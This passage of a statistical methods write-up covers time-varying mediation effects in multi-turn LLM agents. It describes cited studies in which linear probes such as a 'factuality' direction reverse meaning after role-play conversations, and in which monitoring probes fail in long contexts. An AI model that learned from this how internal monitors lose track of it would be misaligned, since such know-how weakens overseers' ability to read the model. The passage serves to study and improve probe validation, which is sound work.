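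They applied the method to the Intern Health Study, the trial of phone notifications for medical interns. Each day, the app sent a notification with probability 0.75. The outcome was the intern's mood score, the mediators were steps and hours of sleep, and the situation was the previous day's mood. The table compares two policies with sending nothing. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Effect on mood | The trial's policy | A policy that depends on the previous day's mood |
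|---|---|---|
| Immediate direct | −0.007 (0.007) | 0.018 (0.006) |
| Immediate mediated | −0.000 (0.001) | −0.001 (0.001) |
| Delayed direct | −0.085 (0.034) | 0.077 (0.030) |
| Delayed mediated | −0.008 (0.004) | −0.005 (0.005) |
| Total | −0.100 (0.041) | 0.090 (0.037) |

Under the trial's policy, neither immediate effect was statistically significant, and the delayed effects made up 93% of the total. Someone who looked only at each notification's effect on the same day's mood would have concluded that notifications were harmless. The second policy looks better, but Ge and colleagues derived it from the trial's own data, so its estimated effect may be too favourable.

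The main weakness is that every delayed effect has to pass through one number, the previous day's mood. Suppose two interns both reported a 7 yesterday, but one usually reports a 5 and the other a 9. Their moods today will probably differ predictably, which violates the Markov assumption. The standard errors therefore understate the uncertainty in the delayed effects.

### Three kinds of change

In an agent episode, at least three things can change between turns.

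**The effect of the intervention.** *Model vs. User* (2026) studied steering models towards particular values in conversation. In one condition, all four steering methods moved the conversation towards valuing power during the first three or four turns, but with one method it had returned by turn 7 to universalism, the value the model favoured without steering. The paper warns that a positive average effect doesn't imply a stable one, because in two of its three models the average reflected a strong early effect that later faded.

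The relation between the internal state and the outcome can change from turn to turn. Early in a ticket, an agent in a high-urgency state might issue a refund at once. Later, after it has read the company's rules, the same state might make it call a supervisor, who refuses the refund.

A probe that detects urgency in a customer's first message may respond to something else twenty turns later.

Suppose a note always raises the probability of a high-urgency state by 0.5. In the first half of an episode, that state raises the wrong-refund rate by 0.4, and in the second half it lowers it by 0.4. The indirect effect is then +0.2 early and −0.2 late. If both halves count equally, the average is zero, and an analyst who reports only the average will conclude that urgency doesn't matter.

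Excursion effects can handle this case because each turn has its own effect. They also condition on the history H_t, so defining them doesn't require stationarity or the Markov assumption.

Fitting one model to all turns, as Qian notes analysts often do, is a less obvious risk. In the example, an outcome model that omits the turn number would show no relation between urgency and refunds. A model fitted to all turns should therefore include the turn number and let the effect of the state vary with it.

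None of these statistical methods can correct for a change in what the direction represents, because they treat M_t as just a number. Suppose urgency works the same way throughout. A note raises the share of high-urgency turns from 0.2 to 0.7, and high urgency raises the wrong-refund rate by 0.4, so the indirect effect is always 0.2. In the second half, however, the probe reads high when urgency is low. A note then lowers the share of high readings from 0.8 to 0.3, and high readings go with a wrong-refund rate 0.4 lower.

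Estimating each half separately still gives the right answer, because (−0.5) × (−0.4) = 0.2. But if the analyst pools the halves and leaves out the turn number, half of the readings are high whether or not there is a note, and the indirect effect appears to be zero. An engineer who tried to prevent refunds by lowering the probe's reading would cause more refunds in the second half.

Other changes in meaning affect even the separate estimates. If the readings become random, the indirect effect appears to be zero and the note's entire effect appears to be direct. If the direction comes to represent politeness, the analyst may correctly estimate an effect through politeness but mislabel it as an effect through urgency.

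### A "factuality" direction that reversed

Such reversals happen in real models. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave it yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, followed by each of the two possible answers. They recorded the residual stream at the answer token and fitted a linear probe (logistic regression) to distinguish true answers from false ones.

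The resulting direction cleanly separated true and false answers to new questions when there was no earlier conversation. The separation reversed after a short exchange in which the user declared an "opposite day" and the model gave two false answers. The direction may have represented the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the regression had to find a direction that worked in both settings.

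The new direction also reversed in replays of two conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. For questions about each conversation's topic, false answers ended up further towards the "factual" side than true ones. For general questions, the direction still separated true answers from false ones correctly.

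The accuracy of the model's own answers followed a similar pattern:

| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | 0% |

An analyst who tested the probe only on general facts late in the chakra conversation would have found nothing wrong. Analysts should therefore test a support agent's probe on statements about the ticket the agent is handling.

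Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Stories had much weaker effects than conversations. A story about a civilisation inside the sun changed the representations very little, and one about a language model becoming conscious changed them somewhat more. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion version showed little change, possibly because it uses its context less.

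A separate experiment steered the model along a direction that predicted, just before it answered, whether it would say "yes" or "no". On the chakra questions, this made "yes" more likely without a conversation but "no" more likely after the chakra conversation. On the consciousness questions, steering had similar effects before and after the conversation. A successful test in one long conversation therefore doesn't guarantee the same result in another.

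This steering doesn't establish that the "factuality" direction influences answers, because it used a different direction at a different token. The factuality readings came from the answer token, too late to affect that answer. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also tested few conversations, and they can't rule out that asking a question changes the role the model is playing. They give strong evidence that a probe's meaning can reverse, but it doesn't show how often this happens to mediators in working agents.

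### Refitting the probe

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in more ordinary conversations. They trained probes to detect when a question lacks the information needed to answer it, then applied them to conversations in which a user reveals a task one piece at a time. In the middle and late layers, where the probes had worked best on single questions, their AUC was between 0.20 and 0.55 for three of four models. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe ranks cases in the wrong order more often than not.

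Probes refitted on the conversations scored 0.925 to 0.935, but a turn's relative position alone scored 0.934, because early turns usually lack information. When Kamiński and colleagues compared only turns with the same number, the refitted probes scored 0.76 to 0.86, and a classifier that used only the text of the user's messages scored 0.79. Refitting made the predictions accurate again, but the probes may have captured no more than the text classifier did. A refitted urgency probe needs the same two comparisons, within each turn number and against a classifier that uses only the text.

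Refitting on long conversations can also be expensive. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), training on long contexts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A redesigned probe trained only on short contexts had a test error of 2.53%, compared with 2.38% for training on long contexts. This is encouraging for long inputs, but an analyst would still have to check whether the direction had reversed.

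The layer that matters may also change between turns. Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, skipped one layer at a time in a Qwen3 model working through a coding task and measured how much the later layers' contributions changed. By turn 4, skipping a layer affected more of the later layers, and more distant ones, than at turn 1. They found the same pattern in other tasks and in a second model, Minimax. But their measure takes the largest change over all token positions, and later prompts have more positions, so some of the increase may reflect prompt length. Researchers who patch the same layer at every turn should check that it matters at each turn.

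### When the transcript keeps growing

A language model can draw on any earlier part of its prompt, so the Markov assumption is hard to satisfy. A customer's mention of a lawyer at turn 2, for example, can still affect the agent at turn 9, even if the analyst's summary of the situation omits it.

*Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) suggests including measurements from enough earlier time points in the state S_t. For an agent, "enough" may mean the whole context, plus anything the user remembers and any state the tools keep. This makes the Markov assumption plausible, but because the transcript grows at every turn, no state ever recurs within an episode, so there are no repeated states to pool.

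In practice, the analyst has to use a summary and check how much it leaves out. One check is whether adding information from older turns improves predictions for new episodes. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) develops a formal test of the Markov property.

Three features of agents complicate this further:

- **Memory.** Some agents save text in files and read it later. S_t then has to include those files as well as the prompt. If they persist between episodes, they also cause interference.
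- **Context summarising.** When a harness replaces a long transcript with a summary, an old note may disappear from the prompt, and the probe suddenly reads activations from a different kind of text. Effects may jump at that turn. The harness can log when this happens, so the analyst can estimate effects before and after it separately.
- **Weight updates between episodes.** New weights change how the model computes M_t from the same text, so an old probe may no longer work. Episodes from before and after the update also come from different systems, and pooling them can hide a change in the effect.

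### Before pooling turns

A reasonable procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the versions of the model and harness, including the rule for summarising context, for the whole experiment.
2. Refit the probe, or at least validate it, at each turn or small group of turns. Use labelled examples from separate episodes, placed in real transcripts and including statements about the episode's own topic.
3. Estimate the effects as a function of the turn number.
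4. Test whether the effects differ before reporting a single average.

The simplest test for the fourth step uses Qian's method with two features, a constant and an indicator for the second half of the episode. In the example with effects of +0.2 and −0.2, the coefficients would be 0.2 for the constant and −0.4 for the indicator.

It is better to pool the two halves only if the confidence interval for the difference between their estimates excludes differences large enough to matter. A non-significant difference isn't enough. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.05 and their errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 0.07, and the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.20 or larger.

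Li, Shi and colleagues developed a more general test for data on sequences of decisions. It estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation before and after a possible change point, then uses resampling to check whether the difference could be due to chance. It can detect sudden and gradual changes. But because it tests whether the best policy stays the same, it could miss a change in how much of an effect passes through a mediator.

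They applied it to weekly step counts from the Intern Health Study and found evidence of changes among interns in emergency medicine and paediatrics, but not in family practice. This is a reason to test stationarity in Ge and colleagues' analysis of mood too, although it doesn't directly contradict that analysis.

For emergency interns, a policy learned only from data after the latest change was estimated to yield 130 to 170 more steps a day than one learned from all the data. For paediatric interns, the policy learned from all the data was better by about 40 to 110 steps. Their behaviour had probably changed twice and was similar before the first change and after the second, so the older data were still useful. Pooling can therefore help even when a test rejects stationarity, if the extra precision outweighs the bias.

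Effects can also seem to change because different episodes reach different turns. If simple tickets end by turn 5, an estimate for turn 20 describes only the difficult ones. Comparing early and late effects only among tickets that reached turn 20 could introduce bias, because the notes may affect how long a ticket lasts. Comparing these effects within ticket types defined before the first note, such as small and large refund requests, is safer.
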